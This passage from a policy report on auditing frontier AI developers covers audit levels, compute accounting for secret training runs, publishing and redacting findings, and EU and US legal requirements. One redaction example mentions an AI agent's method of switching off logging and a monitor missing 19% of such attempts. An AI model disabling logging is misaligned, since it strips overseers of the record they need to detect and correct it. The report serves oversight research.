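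| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware, and facilities at short notice | Almost none; the audit allows for determined cheating | Perhaps by late 2027 |

After three weeks, a level 1 auditor might report that it found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It would probably notice an obvious gap between the company's policies and its documents, but not a gap between the documents and what staff do. A level 2 auditor could find gaps between documents and practice in the areas it examined. It would also repeat a sample of the company's tests, which could reveal that the company had reported only its best results. Neither auditor could expect to discover a training run that the company had kept secret.

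At level 3, the auditor must be able to rule out large secret training runs. One way is to track all the company's computing power and check whether the known uses account for it. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips running for 30 days, or three million chip-days, and its records account for 2.7 million. The other 300,000 might be idle time and failed jobs, or a secret training run. To tell the difference, the auditor needs records that the company can't alter and a way to prove that a particular run produced a particular model. Brundage and colleagues consider such accounting technically challenging and describe level 3 as at least very difficult today.

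A level 4 auditor also has to consider that the company may have tampered with the monitoring equipment or the chips. The auditor would take some chips apart to look for changes, use software mathematically proven to be correct, and compare the findings of several teams that share no tools or suppliers. Brundage and colleagues call this infeasible today, but they think governments might eventually need it to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

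The necessary institutions are missing too. At level 3, someone other than the developer has to pay the auditors, and an oversight body has to receive their unredacted reports. Several accredited auditors would need to commit for years, which would be hard for organizations as small as METR.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. A level 3 or 4 audit could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models.

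Real audits don't always fit one level. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI are long enough for level 2, but OpenAI restricts which staff Apollo may interview and what it may publish from the interviews. A label based on length alone would overstate how much Apollo could verify, so it would be safer to grade such an audit by its weakest feature.

### What developers say outside audits are for

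The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, set out its members' approach to outside assessments in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), before the embedded assessments of 2026. The Forum supports them "where appropriate" to complement, but not replace, a company's internal safety work. Under this approach, developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them, based on what they think will produce useful results.

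The report gives outsiders three roles. They can confirm the developer's own tests, examine the model with methods they choose, or provide expertise and staff that the developer lacks. To confirm a test, they can rerun it, review its design, or check whether the results justify the developer's conclusion. When reviewing the design, they might consider, for example, whether a test about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology.

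The Forum suggests rerunning mainly the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold that would require stronger safeguards, which is a good use of limited time. It also warns that reruns need nearly the same model and full documentation, which are often hard to get, and that models' answers vary even under identical conditions.

The weakness of this position is that developers decide when an outside assessment is appropriate, so a company that expects a bad result can decide against one. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own criteria and change the scope of an audit as problems emerge. The Forum's report doesn't cover that proposal because it excludes broader auditing. Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have since promised outsiders much deeper access than the report describes, so it may no longer reflect what they would accept.

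### Publishing findings and removing secrets

Charnock and colleagues set out four options for what the public learns about an embedded assessment: nothing, a statement that it took place, a summary of the findings, or a detailed report. A bare statement is worth little, because a developer can advertise that outsiders examined its systems even if those outsiders found serious problems. A summary gives the conclusions but may not let readers judge the evidence behind them.

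They recommend a detailed report explaining what the auditors examined, what they found, the evidence for those findings, what remains uncertain, and which earlier recommendations the developer hasn't carried out. The developer should then publish its own response, with a plan for the recommendations it accepts.

The developer would see the report before publication and could use its narrow right to redact, but the auditor would tell readers whether the redactions matter. The auditor would keep editorial control, so the developer couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavorable.

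In the monitoring example, the developer could remove an agent's method of switching off logging, because publishing it would help others do the same, but it shouldn't be able to remove the fact that the monitor missed 19% of these attempts. Many cases are harder to decide. If a flaw is embarrassing and also reveals how a system works, the developer and the auditor can disagree in good faith about whether to publish it.

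When a redaction hides important evidence from the public, as in METR's October report on Anthropic, others can still read it. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Charnock and colleagues would refer serious or unresolved problems to the board or another oversight body and, if that failed, eventually to a government agency.

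Charnock and colleagues note that once a company shares board minutes or incident reports with an auditor, a court may be able to force their disclosure. A company that fears lawsuits may therefore share less, even if it trusts its auditors to keep secrets.

### What the law requires

Most of the new laws require developers to publish documents or report incidents, but far fewer require them to let an independent person check whether what they publish is true. The table covers the main requirements in Europe and the United States, along with proposals and voluntary commitments.

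| Measure | What developers show | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents involving the most capable models | The European Commission's AI Office | Since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A safety framework and a report on each of the most capable models | The AI Office | By a model's release, for companies that sign |
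| | The model itself, for testing | Independent external evaluators | As part of assessing its risks |
| California SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | The public | Since January 2026 |
| | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Incidents usually within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | A safety framework | The public | From January 2027 |
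| | Safety incidents | The state | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | A safety framework that covers the use of outside assessors | The public | Ongoing |
| | Evidence of compliance | An independent auditor | Every year |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Evidence for a voluntary safety certificate | Private bodies approved by the state | When a developer seeks certification |
| California AB 1405, in its 2025 version | Nothing new; AI auditors enroll with the state | The state | Before an auditor's first covered audit |
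| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Internal systems and practices | Outside evaluators placed in the company | Only if Congress passes it |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal controls | An external auditor | Signed in September 2026 |

Illinois has the clearest audit requirement. Charnock and colleagues quote SB 315 as requiring large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". Such an audit could reveal that a company broke its own published rules, but it is less likely to reveal that the rules are too weak, because weak rules are easy to comply with.

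Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most capable models. The Code makes exceptions for models that are about as safe as an earlier one and for companies that can't find a suitable evaluator. The developer itself judges whether a model is about as safe as an earlier one, so an auditor would want to check that comparison.

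California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model's catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require an audit. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. This is similar to Navaie's public log, except that the developer alone decides what to remove.

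SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which may deter little by themselves. By the earlier deterrence formula, if the chance of being caught is 10%, the maximum penalty deters only lies worth less than about $111,000. A frontier developer could gain far more than that by releasing a model a week sooner, so the law depends heavily on the damage to a company's reputation if it is caught. Under the EU AI Act, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, which would deter lies worth up to about €67 million at the same chance of being caught.

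Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, policies and other guidance documents in early 2025. Only eight required or recommended that evaluation reports disclose details such as how the company chose its auditors and who paid them, and only two covered the auditors' access and resources. Without these details, a regulator can't easily tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

Regulators may also lack the expertise to check what developers tell them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, which studies rules on disclosing training data, concludes that existing privacy and consumer protection agencies probably can't investigate misleading disclosures. It recommends that lawmakers create a process for verifying disclosures and, until then, avoid requiring ones that can't be verified. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fill the gap in expertise by appointing independent experts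 to evaluate a model on its behalf and demanding that they be given access to it.
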